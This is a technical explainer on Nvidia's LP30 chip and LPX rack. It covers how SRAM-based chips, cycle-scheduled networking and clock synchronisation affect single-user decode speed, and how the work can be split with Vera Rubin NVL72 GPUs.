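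Some capacity is lost when a model's matrices don't fit the chip's grid. ResNet-50 has layers whose sizes are powers of two, and a block of 256 by 256 weights fills only 64% of a 320 by 320 grid. Groq trained a wider version of the model that used the full grid. It classified 77.2% of images correctly, up from 75.6%, and the paper reports that it took no longer to run. A company serving an existing model can't make this change because the model's dimensions are fixed. Large matrices waste less of the grid, since only the blocks at their edges are partly empty. In Groq's 2022 tests of multiplying matrices with thousands of rows and columns, the TSP reached at least 80% of its peak arithmetic throughput.

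### From the first chip to the LP30

The TSP predates the boom in language models, and *Think Fast* tested it on image recognition. The chip classified 20,400 images per second, one at a time, about four times as many as the competing chips the paper cites. This emphasis on single requests, without batching, later made the design attractive for fast decode. The 2022 paper extended the schedule from one chip to a network of them, so that a compiler could time transfers between chips just as it timed transfers within one.

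Groq designed a second-generation chip for Samsung's 4-nanometre process but never sold it. Patel and colleagues report that the chip's links to other chips failed to reach their advertised speed. They also say that Nvidia had no part in designing the next chip, the LP30. The TSP was made on GlobalFoundries' 14-nanometre process, while the LP30 is made by Samsung and has more SRAM and much faster links than the TSP.

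The table compares the two chips with a Rubin GPU. The TSP figures are for its nominal clock speed of 900 MHz, and the last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | TSP | LP30 | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory for weights | 230 MB SRAM | 500 MB SRAM | 288 GB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | About 50 TB/s | 150 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s (original target 22) |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 0.75 quadrillion | 1.2 quadrillion | 17.5 quadrillion |
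| Operations per byte read | 15 | 8 | 910 |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 4.6 microseconds | 3.3 microseconds | 15 milliseconds |

Between the TSP and the LP30, memory bandwidth tripled, memory capacity slightly more than doubled, and arithmetic throughput rose by only 60%. A faster clock could explain all of that last increase, because four grids of the old size would reach 1.2 quadrillion operations per second at about 1.46 GHz. The design has shifted further towards moving data quickly, which is what decode for a few users needs.

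The LP30 has nearly eight times the memory bandwidth of the Rubin GPU but less than a five-hundredth of the memory. Its SRAM takes up much more chip area per bit than the GPU's HBM, and it occupies space on the processor that could otherwise hold arithmetic units. Patel and colleagues describe a chip with a large area of SRAM and very little for matrix multiplication. The GPU's HBM is in separate stacks, which leaves its processor free for arithmetic.

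A chip's ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth determines how much it gains from batching. Decode needs two operations per weight for each user. The LP30 can perform eight operations for each byte it reads from memory, so at 8 bits per weight, four users would fully occupy its arithmetic units. A Rubin GPU could in principle serve about 455 users before arithmetic became the limit. Beyond four users, each additional user would lengthen the LP30's calculations, even though all users share the same weights.

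The real threshold may be somewhat higher. In the TSP, at a clock speed of 1 GHz, the SRAM could supply about 55 TB/s, but the streams could carry about 20 TB/s, counting both inputs and results. Nvidia's specifications for the LP30 don't include stream bandwidth. If the proportion is the same, the LP30's streams could carry around 55 TB/s of the SRAM's 150 TB/s, and arithmetic would become the limit at about 11 users. The LP30 would then read weights about three times as fast as a Rubin GPU, a much smaller advantage than the headline figures suggest.

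Doing without HBM also helps Nvidia with supply. HBM and capacity on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which other leading AI chips use, are both scarce. The LP30 needs neither, and because it is a single piece of silicon, it also doesn't need advanced packaging. Patel and colleagues therefore regard its production as a true addition to what Nvidia can sell.

The LP30 is close to the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. If its area is 800 square millimetres, about 65 fit on a wafer, but reconciling press estimates of the number of wafers and racks would require 102.

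The LP30's smallest number format is 8-bit floating point (FP8), while Nvidia's GPUs can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. Each weight therefore takes at least one byte when the matrix units use it, and the chip's 500 MB of SRAM has to hold the weights, the program and any intermediate results. At 8 bits per weight, one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B takes 235 MB, so an LP30 could hold only two of that small model's 28 layers. ServeTheHome points out that the LP35's 4-bit format should ease this memory constraint.

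## How 256 chips work as one machine

Each LP30 has 500 MB of SRAM, so Gemma 4 31B at 8 bits per weight needs about 62 chips just to store its weights. The speed of the LPX rack therefore depends on how the chips share the work and how quickly they pass results to one another.

The simplest way to split a model across chips is to give each group of chips a few of its layers. Each group processes the token and passes the result to the next, which StorageReview compares to an assembly line. This solves the memory problem but doesn't speed up the output for one user. The next token can't start until the previous one is finished, so with a single user only one group works at a time. To finish a token sooner, several chips have to work on the same layer at once. In this method, called tensor parallelism, the chips split each calculation and combine the results.

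### Splitting one multiplication between two chips

Multiplying the input (2, 1, 3) from the earlier example by the weight columns (1, 0, 2) and (1, 4, −3) gives (8, −3). Two chips can split the matrix by columns. Chip A holds the first column and calculates 8, while chip B holds the second and calculates −3. Each chip needs the whole input but reads only half the weights.

They can also split it by rows. Chip A holds the first two rows and needs only the 2 and the 1 from the input, and chip B holds the last row and needs only the 3:

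Chip A: (2×1 + 1×0, 2×1 + 1×4) = (2, 6)

Chip B: (3×2, 3×(−3)) = (6, −9)

Neither chip has a usable answer yet. They have to add their results to get (8, −3).

An FFN first multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that makes it longer and then by a second matrix that makes it shorter again. If software splits the first matrix by columns and the second by rows, each chip ends up with exactly the part of the long vector that it needs for its rows, so the chips have to exchange data only once, at the end. Attention allows a similar trick, because different chips can handle different heads. A layer therefore needs about two exchanges, one after attention and one after the FFN. A model with 60 layers needs about 120 exchanges for every token, and each has to finish before the next calculation can start.

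### The fixed cost of every transfer

Nvidia divides the time for a transfer between chips into two parts:

time per transfer = first-bit latency + data size ÷ bandwidth

First-bit latency is the delay before any data arrives. On an ordinary network, it includes the time to choose a link, get the sender and receiver ready, and decide which transfer goes first if two need the same link. It doesn't depend on the size of the transfer.

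Suppose a token's vector has 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each, or 10 KB, and the connection carries 1 TB/s. The data takes 0.01 microseconds to send. If the latency, the delay before the first bit arrives, is 5 microseconds, the whole transfer takes 5.01 microseconds, and doubling the bandwidth would shorten it by only about a thousandth. With 1,000 users in a batch, the data grows to 10 MB and takes 10 microseconds to send, so the latency is only a third of the total and occurs once for the whole batch.

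The next table shows how this affects tensor parallelism for one user. It assumes a 31-billion-parameter model with 60 layers on Rubin GPUs, so each layer has about 517 MB of weights. It counts only weight reads and two transfers per layer. Both latencies are illustrative, though the shorter one matches the figure reported for the LPX rack.

| GPUs sharing a layer | Time to read the weights | Total per layer, 5 µs latency | Speedup | Total per layer, 0.35 µs latency | Speedup |
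|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9 µs | 26.9 µs | 1 | 26.9 µs | 1 |
| 8 | 3.4 µs | 13.4 µs | 2.0 | 4.1 µs | 6.6 |
| 72 | 0.4 µs | 10.4 µs | 2.6 | 1.1 µs | 25 |

With the longer latency, 72 GPUs are hardly faster than eight because they spend nearly all their time waiting for data. At a latency of 15 microseconds, eight GPUs would take 33.4 microseconds per layer, which is slower than one GPU. Nvidia's engineers therefore had more to gain from reducing the fixed delay than from adding bandwidth.

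### Scheduling the network in advance

Each LP30 has 96 links, each of which connects directly to one other chip and runs at 112 gigabits (14 GB) per second in each direction. Nvidia calls these chip-to-chip (C2C) links, but Groq designed them, and they are unrelated to NVLink-C2C, which connects Nvidia's CPUs and GPUs. StorageReview reports that the links on Groq's first chip ran at 30 gigabits per second per lane and that the method of scheduling them has stayed the same.

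The compiler schedules links much as it schedules matrix and vector units. According to Nvidia, it sets when each 320-byte vector leaves its chip, which link it takes and when it arrives. An LPU sends a vector in the cycle it is ready, and the receiving chip uses it in the cycle it arrives. The packets don't carry an address, because the receiving chip's program already has an instruction for whatever arrives on that link in that cycle. On many other systems, one chip first sends a request to send or receive data, another confirms that the data is available and finds it, and the transfer may then wait for other traffic.

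Some pairs of chips have no direct link, so a chip in between receives the vector on one link and forwards it on another. The compiler schedules this relay too, and it can spread a large transfer over several routes. ServeTheHome notes that the network has no hardware flow control, which would pause a sender when the receiver is busy, and no virtual channels, which would keep one blocked transfer from holding up others on the same link. A correct schedule never creates the congestion that these features manage.

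The drawback is that the network can't adapt while a program is running. An ordinary network resends a damaged packet, but on the LPX rack the second copy would arrive too late for the instruction that needs it. Presumably, either the receiving chip has to correct errors on arrival or the system has to repeat part of the calculation. If a chip or link fails completely, the operator would need a program compiled for the remaining hardware.

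### Keeping 256 clocks together

A schedule that is accurate to the clock cycle works only if all the chips are synchronized to the same cycle. Each LPU has its own clock, and no two clocks run at exactly the same speed. The LP30 runs at 1.5 GHz (Nvidia, 2026), so two clocks that differ by ten parts per million would drift apart by 15,000 cycles per second, or one cycle every 67 microseconds. The chips would be about four cycles apart by the time the rack generated one token with Gemma 4 31B, and vectors would start to arrive out of step with the instructions that use them.

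Nvidia describes its method for keeping the chips aligned as plesiosynchronous, meaning nearly synchronous. The chips' clocks remain separate, but the link protocol cancels the drift between them in hardware, and software periodically realigns the chips. The compiler can then plan as if the whole rack ran on one clock, and the chips don't need large buffers to hold data that arrives early. Nvidia says the method can align thousands of LPUs, and Tom's Hardware reports that the system scales past 1,000, which would be about four racks.

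### Sending results before the calculation ends

The chips can also hide part of the transfer time by sending finished results while calculating the rest. Each column of a matrix product is a separate sum, so a chip finishes the first 320 columns long before the last. At 8 bits per number, those columns fill exactly one vector, which the chip sends immediately.

Suppose a chip has to calculate 2,240 columns, or seven vectors, and needs 100 nanoseconds to calculate each vector and 60 to send it. If it finishes the whole matrix before sending anything, it needs 700 nanoseconds to calculate and another 420 to send, or 1,120 in total. If it sends each vector as soon as it is ready, only the last 60 nanoseconds of sending come after the calculation, and the total falls to 760. GPUs also overlap calculation and communication, but Nvidia argues that the LPX compiler can do it in smaller pieces.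 Smaller pieces matter most with one user, when there is little data to divide.

This does not remove the delay before the last vector arrives. Tom's Hardware gives the chip-to-chip latency as 350 nanoseconds, or about 525 clock cycles. A 320-byte vector takes only 23 nanoseconds to pass through one link, so even here most of the delay is fixed. Most of the 350 nanoseconds must come from the electronics that prepare the data for the link and recover it at the other end, since a signal crosses two metres of copper in roughly 10 nanoseconds.

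### The trays and the rack

Nvidia has described two versions of the rack. The version announced in March had 32 trays, each holding eight LPUs and measuring 1U high (1U, the standard unit of rack height, is about 44 millimetres). The version in the December post has 16 trays, each 2U high and holding 16 LPUs. Both versions fill the same height and contain 256 chips. StorageReview's August report describes the new design in its text and the old one in a picture caption, which probably explains some of the confusion between the two.

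The production rack almost certainly has 16 trays of 16 LPUs. Nvidia most recently described it this way, and its picture of a tray shows eight LPUs on top of the board and eight underneath. Each tray also contains a host processor, a BlueField-4 chip for networking and storage, two 400-gigabit Ethernet ports, and two programmable chips (FPGAs) with their own DRAM. According to ServeTheHome, the FPGAs connect the LPUs, which run on a fixed schedule, to GPUs and outside storage that don't follow it.

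| | One LP30 | One tray | One rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP30 chips | 1 | 16 | 256 |
| SRAM | 500 MB | 8 GB | 128 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 150 TB/s | 2.4 PB/s | 38.4 PB/s (Nvidia lists 40) |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 1.2 quadrillion | 20 quadrillion | 315 quadrillion |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth | 2.5 TB/s | 40 TB/s | 640 TB/s |
| DRAM outside the LPUs | None | About 0.75 TB | 12 TB |

The tray's bandwidth, arithmetic and DRAM figures are calculated from the other figures. At 1.5 GHz, 256 chips with the same four matrix grids as Groq's first chip would reach the rack's 315 quadrillion operations per second, so the LP30's extra arithmetic speed probably comes entirely from its faster clock.

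The 640 TB/s figure counts each byte twice, once when a chip sends it and again when another receives it, so the chips can exchange about 320 TB/s. A single LP30 can send about 1.25 TB/s, less than a hundredth of the rate at which it can read from its own SRAM, so the compiler leaves the weights where they are and moves only the much smaller intermediate results.

Within a tray, every LPU connects directly to the other 15. In the March design, groups of directly connected chips had only eight members. Connectors at the back of each tray plug into a copper backplane that joins the 16 trays without cables. A chip has too few links to connect directly to all 255 others, so some vectors must pass through a third chip. Nvidia hasn't published the exact wiring, but if every chip has a link to the chip in the same position in each other tray, any vector can reach its destination in two hops, one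 between trays and one within a tray. Nvidia describes the network as having a low diameter, meaning that few hops separate any two chips.

Optical links on the front of the trays connect to other racks. The December picture shows 64 per tray, or four per chip. StorageReview's August text gives 32, which was correct for the March tray with eight chips. StorageReview concluded in March, from Groq's documentation and explanations from Nvidia staff at GTC, that half of these links go to the rack on the left and half to the rack on the right, always to the tray at the same height. If that is still true, a rack can send about 7.2 TB/s to each neighbour. The two connections together use only one in 24 of the rack's links, so the compiler should keep heavy traffic inside a rack and send only compact results between racks.

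### Where 291 microseconds go

In the August test by Artificial Analysis, the rack generated 3,431 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B, or one token every 291 microseconds. Memory bandwidth can explain very little of this time. If all 256 chips read their share of the 31 GB of weights together, they need:

31 GB ÷ 38.4 PB/s = 0.8 microseconds

At Nvidia's rounded figure of 40 PB/s, the result is about the same. The arithmetic, roughly 62 billion operations, would take 0.2 microseconds at peak speed. Reading a 13 GB KV cache would add 0.3 microseconds. The test results support this estimate, since the rack was about as fast with 10,000 tokens of context (3,382 tokens per second) as with 100,000. If reading memory took up much of the time, a cache ten times as large should have slowed the rack down.

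If the model has 60 layers, a common depth for a dense model of this size, each layer takes 4.9 microseconds, or about 7,300 clock cycles. The chips could spend much of that time waiting for data from one another. Each layer has two exchanges, and each exchange has two stages. In the first stage, the chips send one another their partial results, and each chip adds up one section of the vector. In the second, each chip sends its finished section to all the others. If all 256 chips share each layer and a vector needs two hops per stage, each layer requires eight hops, which take 2.8 microseconds at 350 nanoseconds each.

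The compiler could instead give each tray about four layers. Only one tray would then work at a time, with a sixteenth of the rack's memory bandwidth, but each stage would need only one hop.

| Estimated time per token | All 256 chips share each layer | One tray of 16 works at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 0.8 µs | 13 µs |
| Exchanges within the 60 layers | 168 µs | 84 µs |
| Passing the result from tray to tray | None | 5 µs |
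| Total | 169 µs | 102 µs |
| Left over from 291 µs | 122 µs | 189 µs |

These are rough estimates, and Nvidia has not published how it divided the model. Still, the estimates show that using more chips for each layer can make each token take longer to generate, even though the chips read the weights 16 times faster. The second column may be somewhat optimistic. If the LP30's internal streams carry only around 55 TB/s, reading the weights one tray at a time would take 35 microseconds instead of 13.

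Several things could account for the remaining time. Each layer has a dozen or so dependent steps, from calculating the queries to the last addition after the FFN, and at each step data must travel across the chip and through a unit. Nvidia says the rack also divides the KV cache between chips for long contexts. The chips must then combine their attention scores, which adds at least one more exchange per layer. After the last layer, the system must still compare the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary, choose one and send it to the user.

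Under the first layout, halving the chip-to-chip latency would save 84 microseconds per token and raise the speed from 3,431 to about 4,800 tokens per second. Doubling the memory bandwidth would save 0.4 microseconds. The same reasoning applies to GPUs. An NVL72 rack could read all 31 GB in about 22 microseconds if its 72 GPUs shared the work perfectly, which would allow about 45,000 tokens per second. The speed a whole rack of either kind can reach for one user therefore depends mainly on how fast its chips can coordinate. Much of the LPX rack's advantage probably comes from its network, although its SRAM gets most of the attention.

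Speculative decoding would change this calculation. If the rack accepts an average of three tokens per pass, each pass takes 874 microseconds instead of 291, or 14.6 microseconds per layer, and the hardware is much further from its limits than it appears in the table. Nvidia didn't say in its account of the test whether the rack used the technique, but there are signs that it did in other tests. On a set of coding problems, Nvidia measured a median of 4,767 tokens per second with the same model, and a fifth of the problems ran at more than 5,520. A dense model on hardware with fixed timing should take almost the same time for every pass, whatever the text. With speculative decoding, the speed varies because some texts are easier to draft than others.

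Nvidia also showed a demonstration at Hot Chips that reached 10,996 tokens per second. For a single user, that would be 91 microseconds per token, less than either total in the table. The rack most likely produced several tokens per pass, unless the figure is the combined output for several users.

The 291-microsecond figure is also uncertain because Gemma may have generated slightly more or fewer tokens than the test counted. Gemma has its own tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, but Artificial Analysis counts every model's output with the same tokenizer so that it can compare them.

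### Predicting the power a rack will draw

A chip draws far more current when its matrix units are working than when they are waiting for data. *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (More Than Moore, 2026) mentions one analyst's estimate of 600 watts for an LP30, which the publication could not confirm. At 0.75 volts, that would be 800 amps per chip, and 256 chips would draw about 154 kilowatts, excluding the rest of the rack.

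When a chip's demand for current rises suddenly, the voltage regulators and wiring can't deliver it at once, and the voltage at the chip dips, which engineers call droop. If the voltage falls too far, circuits switch too slowly and produce errors. When demand stops suddenly, the voltage overshoots. Designers usually protect a chip by supplying a higher voltage than it needs, so that it still works during the worst droop. This wastes power the rest of the time, because power rises roughly with the square of the voltage.

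Running 256 chips on one schedule could make this problem worse, because the LPUs in a rack may all wait for the same exchange and then start multiplying in the same few cycles. In a room of unrelated computers, some start working as others stop, so the changes partly cancel out.

The compiler sets when each unit will be busy before the program starts. ServeTheHome reports from the Hot Chips talk that the rack uses this schedule to smooth its power consumption and to request current from the regulators before the chips need it. Nvidia said this reduces voltage droop by 60%, presumably compared with the same hardware without the technique, and also reduces overshoot.

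As an illustration with invented voltages, suppose a chip needs at least 0.70 volts and its worst droop is 0.10 volts, so the designers supply 0.80. If the droop shrinks by 60% to 0.04 volts, they can supply 0.74, and the power used for switching falls by about 14%. Alternatively, they could keep the voltage at 0.80 and run the chip at a higher clock speed. Nvidia has not said how it divides the benefit between lower power and higher speed. In a 15 September article in its technical series *Groq 3 LPX* (2026), Nvidia credits deterministic execution for power-efficient inference at high speeds per user.

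ServeTheHome reports that the compiler also spreads work across the chip so that no area gets too hot. Most processors temporarily lower their clock speed when they overheat. This would be much more disruptive on an LPU, because a chip that slowed down on its own would fall behind the other 255 and miss their data.

Nvidia's GPU racks have to limit power swings without a complete schedule. Nvidia describes controls for its GB200 hardware that limit how fast power can rise, set a minimum level of consumption and delay the drop when work stops. The minimum level protects the electricity supply but uses power even when there is no useful work. Nvidia is concerned about the grid, where power stations may need one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. The LPX rack's predictable timing helps less over minutes, because the compiler schedules what the chips do in every cycle of a program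 but can't predict when users will send requests.

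## Three ways to divide the work with Vera Rubin NVL72

An LPX rack has 128 GB of SRAM and an NVL72 rack has 20.7 TB of HBM, so most large models need both. In its August technical post, Nvidia describes three ways to share the work, which differ mainly in how often the racks have to wait for each other.

| | Stored on the NVL72 | Stored on the LPX | What crosses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
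| GPUs do prefill, LPX does all decoding | All the weights, and the KV cache while the GPUs build it | All the weights and the KV cache | The KV cache | Once per turn |
| GPUs do attention, LPX does the FFNs | Attention weights and the KV cache | FFN weights | One vector per user in each direction | At every full-attention layer, for every token |
| LPX drafts, GPUs check | The main model and its KV cache | A small draft model and its own KV cache | Draft tokens and the result of the check | Once per check |

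### Prefill on the GPUs, all decoding on the LPX rack

In the simplest arrangement, the GPUs do prefill and send the KV cache to the LPX rack, which generates the whole answer. Operators of GPU-only systems already split prefill and generation between machines. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) credits two earlier systems, Splitwise and DistServe, with demonstrating this method on Earth. In *Should You Split Decode?*, Hadidi (2026) describes it as now standard industry practice.

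When the same GPUs handle both prefill and decode, one user's 100,000-token prefill can delay everyone else's decode. Separate pools avoid this and let a decode machine batch requests from several prefill machines. The size of the gain varies a lot. The cloud company Vultr ran DeepSeek V3.2, a large open MoE model, with one request at a time and got the first token after 691 milliseconds with separate pools and 2,264 without. Vultr attributes this to prefill no longer competing with decode, but a single request has no other users to compete with, so part of the gain probably came from some other difference between the two setups. Vultr found undivided serving simpler and faster for most workloads on a single eight-GPU machine. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) reports that separation reduced tokens per joule by 4% for a model with a million-token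 context, because of the overhead of moving data.

Moving the cache to an LPX rack should be quick if all 16 trays take part. Each tray has two 400-gigabit Ethernet ports, so together they can receive about 1.6 TB/s. A 13 GB cache, roughly what 100,000 tokens take in Llama 3 8B, would arrive in 8 milliseconds. Using only one tray would take 130 milliseconds, over a fifth of the time the rack takes to generate a 2,000-token answer at 3,431 tokens per second. The GPUs can also send the keys and values of the early layers while they are still calculating the later ones.

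The two kinds of chip store data differently, which complicates the transfer. *HAWK* (2026), which pairs Nvidia GPUs for prefill with another company's chips for decode, lists this as one of its main problems. Software for copying a cache directly between GPUs already exists, but software for transfers between different kinds of chip is much less developed. For an LPX rack, something has to split the cache into 320-byte vectors and deliver each one to the chip and address the compiler assigned in advance.

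Agents add a further complication because both the LPX rack and the GPUs process new parts of the context. Suppose the LPX rack generates 2,000 tokens, the agent runs a test, and the test prints another 3,000. The GPUs need keys and values for all 5,000 new tokens before they can finish the next prefill, but only the LPX rack has them for the 2,000 it generated. The rack could send them back, or the GPUs could process those tokens again. For a dense 31-billion-parameter model, processing 2,000 tokens takes about 7 milliseconds at one GPU's peak speed, so repeating the work may well be easier.

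This arrangement suits models whose weights and caches both fit in SRAM. Gemma 4 31B at 8 bits per weight leaves up to 97 GB for caches, programs and intermediate results. Larger models need more racks, and each additional user with a long context leaves less space for weights.

The rack also has 12 TB of DRAM, most of it attached to the FPGAs in its trays. Patel and colleagues say that operators can keep KV caches there, but reading them would be much slower than from SRAM. They report one 100-gigabit link between each LPU and its FPGA, so the 256 links together carry 3.2 TB/s, less than a ten-thousandth of the SRAM's bandwidth. Reading a 13 GB cache over those links would take about 4 milliseconds per token, which limits output to about 250 tokens per second.

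The published LPX speed tests most likely used this arrangement or an LPX rack working alone. Nvidia doesn't say which configuration ran the Gemma test or what hardware handled the prefill. But it says the LPX rack's network speeds up attention at long context, and it expects the speed to hold for several hundred thousand tokens because the rack has fast access to its SRAM. Both statements imply that the LPUs read the cache themselves. The 3,431 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured, and the 4,767 that Nvidia measured on coding problems, are therefore evidence of how fast LPUs alone can decode a fairly small model.

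### Attention on the GPUs, feed-forward layers on the LPX rack

For the largest models, Nvidia divides each layer between the racks, a method called attention–FFN disaggregation (AFD). The GPUs keep the KV cache and compute attention. They send the result to the LPX rack, which runs the FFN or the selected experts and returns the output so the GPUs can start the next layer.

The division follows from what each part has to store. StorageReview calculated that the FFNs make up 95% to 99% of the stored size of seven well-known MoE models. Their weights don't grow with the context, so the number of LPX racks depends only on the model. The GPUs have room for the growing KV cache. DeepSeek R1, which has 61 layers, compresses the keys and values of each token to 576 numbers per layer. At 16 bits per number, the cache for a 100,000-token context takes 7 GB. An LPX rack with nothing else in its SRAM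 could hold 18 such caches, and an NVL72 rack could hold more than 2,000.

This arrangement requires constant communication. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same structure as R1, has 58 MoE layers. Hadidi counts two crossings for each, or 116 per token. If the three remaining layers, which have ordinary FFNs, also use the LPX rack, the total is 122.

Each crossing carries little data. R1 represents a token inside the model as a vector of 7,168 numbers, or 14,336 bytes at 16 bits each. A round trip is therefore about 29 KB per layer and 1.75 MB per token, and a 2,000-token answer requires sending 3.5 GB between the racks. A single handover of the 100,000-token cache would send twice as much. But the handover is one large transfer, while the 3.5 GB is split into 244,000 small ones, and each has to arrive before the answer can continue.

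### A budget of 41 microseconds per layer

Nvidia presents this pairing as a way to reach about 400 tokens per second for each user of a two-trillion-parameter model with 400,000 tokens of context. At that speed a token has 2.5 milliseconds. Spread over 61 layers, that gives:

2,500 µs ÷ 61 = 41 µs per layer

Attention, both crossings and the FFN must fit within those 41 microseconds. R1's dimensions are public, so it can stand in for Nvidia's larger model.

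Hadidi estimates a delay of 4 microseconds per hop on links between racks and also considers a delay of 8. Sending 14 KB through one 400-gigabit port adds only 0.3 microseconds each way, so a round trip takes about 8.6 microseconds with the 4-microsecond estimate. If the GPU sent a separate copy to each of the eight experts that R1 selects, sending the outgoing data would take 2.3 microseconds, still less than the fixed delay.

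**FFN.** Each expert has 44 million weights, so the eight selected experts and the one that every token uses take up 396 MB at 8 bits. Reading them would take 2.6 microseconds even if all nine were on a single LPU. In the Gemma test, the rack spent about 4.9 microseconds on each layer, including attention, assuming the model has 60 layers. Allowing 5 microseconds for the FFN is probably enough.

**Attention.** R1 has about 187 million attention weights per layer. At 8 bits each, a Rubin GPU takes 9.7 microseconds to read them. With 400,000 tokens of context, reading that layer's part of the cache takes another 24 microseconds. Several GPUs can share this work, but they then have to exchange results. The table includes four hops of 2 microseconds each, the slow end of Hadidi's range for links within a rack.

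| Microseconds per layer, one user | One GPU, 100,000 tokens | One GPU, 400,000 tokens | Eight GPUs, 400,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the attention weights | 9.7 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| Reading the KV cache | 6.0 | 24.0 | 3.0 |
| Exchanges between GPUs | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Crossing to the LPX rack and back | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| FFN on the LPX rack | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Total (budget: 41) | 29.3 | 47.3 | 25.8 |

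At 400,000 tokens, a single GPU misses the target, while eight GPUs meet it with 15 microseconds to spare. Adding a delay of 8 microseconds per hop between racks raises the eight-GPU total to about 34 microseconds, which still meets the target. The real margin is smaller, because the estimate leaves out the time a GPU takes to start each piece of work and any waiting at the bridge between the racks. Even so, 400 tokens per second looks achievable in theory.

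Even if attention and the FFN took no time, 61 round trips of 8.6 microseconds for each token would limit a user to about 1,900 tokens per second, well below the speed the LPX rack reached with Gemma. Only faster links, fewer crossings or several tokens per pass could raise that limit.

Newer models can need fewer crossings. In its August post, Nvidia says data crosses once per full-attention layer, meaning a layer that attends to the whole context. In many models, most layers now use forms of attention that need less computation. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* reports that one layer in six uses full attention in Gemma 4, so a 60-layer version would need ten round trips instead of 60. The LPX rack would have to compute the attention for the other layers itself and store whatever data that requires. For GLM-5.2, the model with the million-token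 context, the paper reports 1.55 times the tokens per joule of an undivided system. Crossing only at the full-attention layers contributes to that gain, as do running prefill beside attention and fetching cached data early.

### Keeping both racks busy

With one user, the GPUs are idle while the LPUs run the FFN, and the LPUs are then idle while the GPUs compute attention. The usual remedy is to divide the users into small groups, called micro-batches. While the LPX rack runs the FFN for group A, the GPUs compute attention for group B, and then the groups swap. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025), a paper on a ByteDance system, calls this a ping-pong pipeline. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia also runs micro-batches on both racks at once.

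Hadidi gives a formula for the time between one token and the next when M groups share a model with L similar layers:

T = L × max(M × longest stage, attention + sending + FFN + returning)

The second term is the time one group needs to get through a layer, and no amount of overlap can shorten it. The first term takes over when a stage has so many groups to serve that they start to queue. In the eight-GPU example, attention is the longest stage at 12.2 microseconds, including the exchanges between GPUs. With one user per group, the formula gives:

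| Groups | Time per token | Tokens/s for each user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 ms | 635 | 635 |
| 2 | 1.57 ms | 635 | 1,270 |
| 3 | 2.23 ms | 448 | 1,344 |
| 4 | 2.98 ms | 336 | 1,344 |

Adding a second group doubles the output without slowing any user. A third adds only 6% because the GPUs are already busy all the time, and a fourth drops each user's speed below the 400-token target without increasing output. The LPX racks would still have plenty of spare capacity. If each layer's experts have their own LPUs, those LPUs work on a token for 5 microseconds and then wait for the other 60 layers, so the racks could serve many sets of eight GPUs at once.

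The best number of groups depends on the links and changes as the answers grow. *Analytical Provisioning for Attention-FFN Disaggregated LLM Serving under Stochastic Workloads* (2026) says a system typically needs three or more to hide the transfers. It adds that attention takes longer with every new token while the FFN does not, so a schedule that starts out balanced soon leaves idle gaps. More groups also need more memory. Fan (2026), in *Q-First*, objects that every extra sequence brings its own KV cache, adding to the memory load that separating the hardware was meant to reduce. Fan proposes making the query available early instead. Nearly all of attention's work needs only the current query and the tokens already stored, so the system could do most of it while the FFN is still running.

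### The bridge and the software

The FPGAs reconcile the LPUs' fixed schedule with the GPUs' variable timing. According to Patel and colleagues, the FPGAs convert the LPUs' own link protocol to Ethernet, which carries the data through Nvidia's Spectrum-X switches to the GPUs. Each FPGA serves eight LPUs and also connects them to the tray's host processor. The FPGAs are also linked to one another, probably to help coordinate timing.

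Nvidia hasn't published how the bridge handles late data. The obvious method is to hold each arriving vector until the next open slot in the LPU program. If the compiler provided a slot every 2 microseconds, a vector would wait 1 microsecond on average, or 61 microseconds per token over 61 layers, which is about 2% of the time budget. A vector that missed its slot would wait for the next one, and the rest of the LPU schedule could continue.

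Dynamo, Nvidia's software for running a model across many machines, decides which hardware handles each request. It sends prefill to GPU workers and, where possible, directs a request to a worker that already has the relevant KV cache. It also schedules requests by how quickly their users need an answer, so that interactive sessions don't wait behind background work. Nvidia says Dynamo also manages the exchange between attention and the FFN.

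Dynamo probably sets up that exchange and leaves the individual transfers to the hardware. In *FastAFD*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a divided system on Nvidia's older GB200 NVL72 rack, where a layer takes a few hundred microseconds. Going through the host processor within each layer still caused a noticeable delay, so they had the GPUs start the transfers themselves, but this uses 24 of the processing cores on every attention GPU for communication instead of attention. At 41 microseconds per layer, software has even less time to intervene.

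Dynamo can also change the number of prefill and decode workers while a service is running, according to Nvidia's *Disaggregated Serving*. This may be valuable when models change after a company has bought its hardware. Hadidi modelled companies that buy early and face such changes. Those that kept the original division of work lost a median of 36% of the performance they could have had, while readjusting it on the same hardware reduced the loss to 9%.

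### Whether dividing each layer pays

Results from GPU-only systems are mixed. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) describes one of the first production systems to separate attention from the FFN so that each part can run on the hardware that suits it. MegaScale-Infer reported up to 1.90 times the decode throughput per GPU of undivided systems, and ByteDance has used the method on nearly 10,000 GPUs.

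Fu and colleagues found much smaller gains against a stronger baseline. They compared their system with vLLM, a widely used serving program, on three MoE models with contexts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. When vLLM spread the experts over only four GPUs, the divided system produced up to 2.36 times as much text per GPU. But vLLM can also spread the experts over 16 or 32 GPUs, which frees much of the same memory without a divided system. Against that setup, the divided system produced 1.10 times as much text per GPU for the model and context that had given 2.36, and between 0.99 and 1.17 times as much across all nine tests.

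Their best result shows where the gain goes. For Qwen3-235B with 16,000 tokens, the system used 11 groups of GPUs for attention and one for the experts. The attention GPUs each produced 1.28 times as much as a GPU in the undivided system, because they had room for larger batches and did not have to stop for the experts. The expert GPUs served no users of their own, so the gain over all the GPUs was:

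1.28 × 11/12 = 1.17

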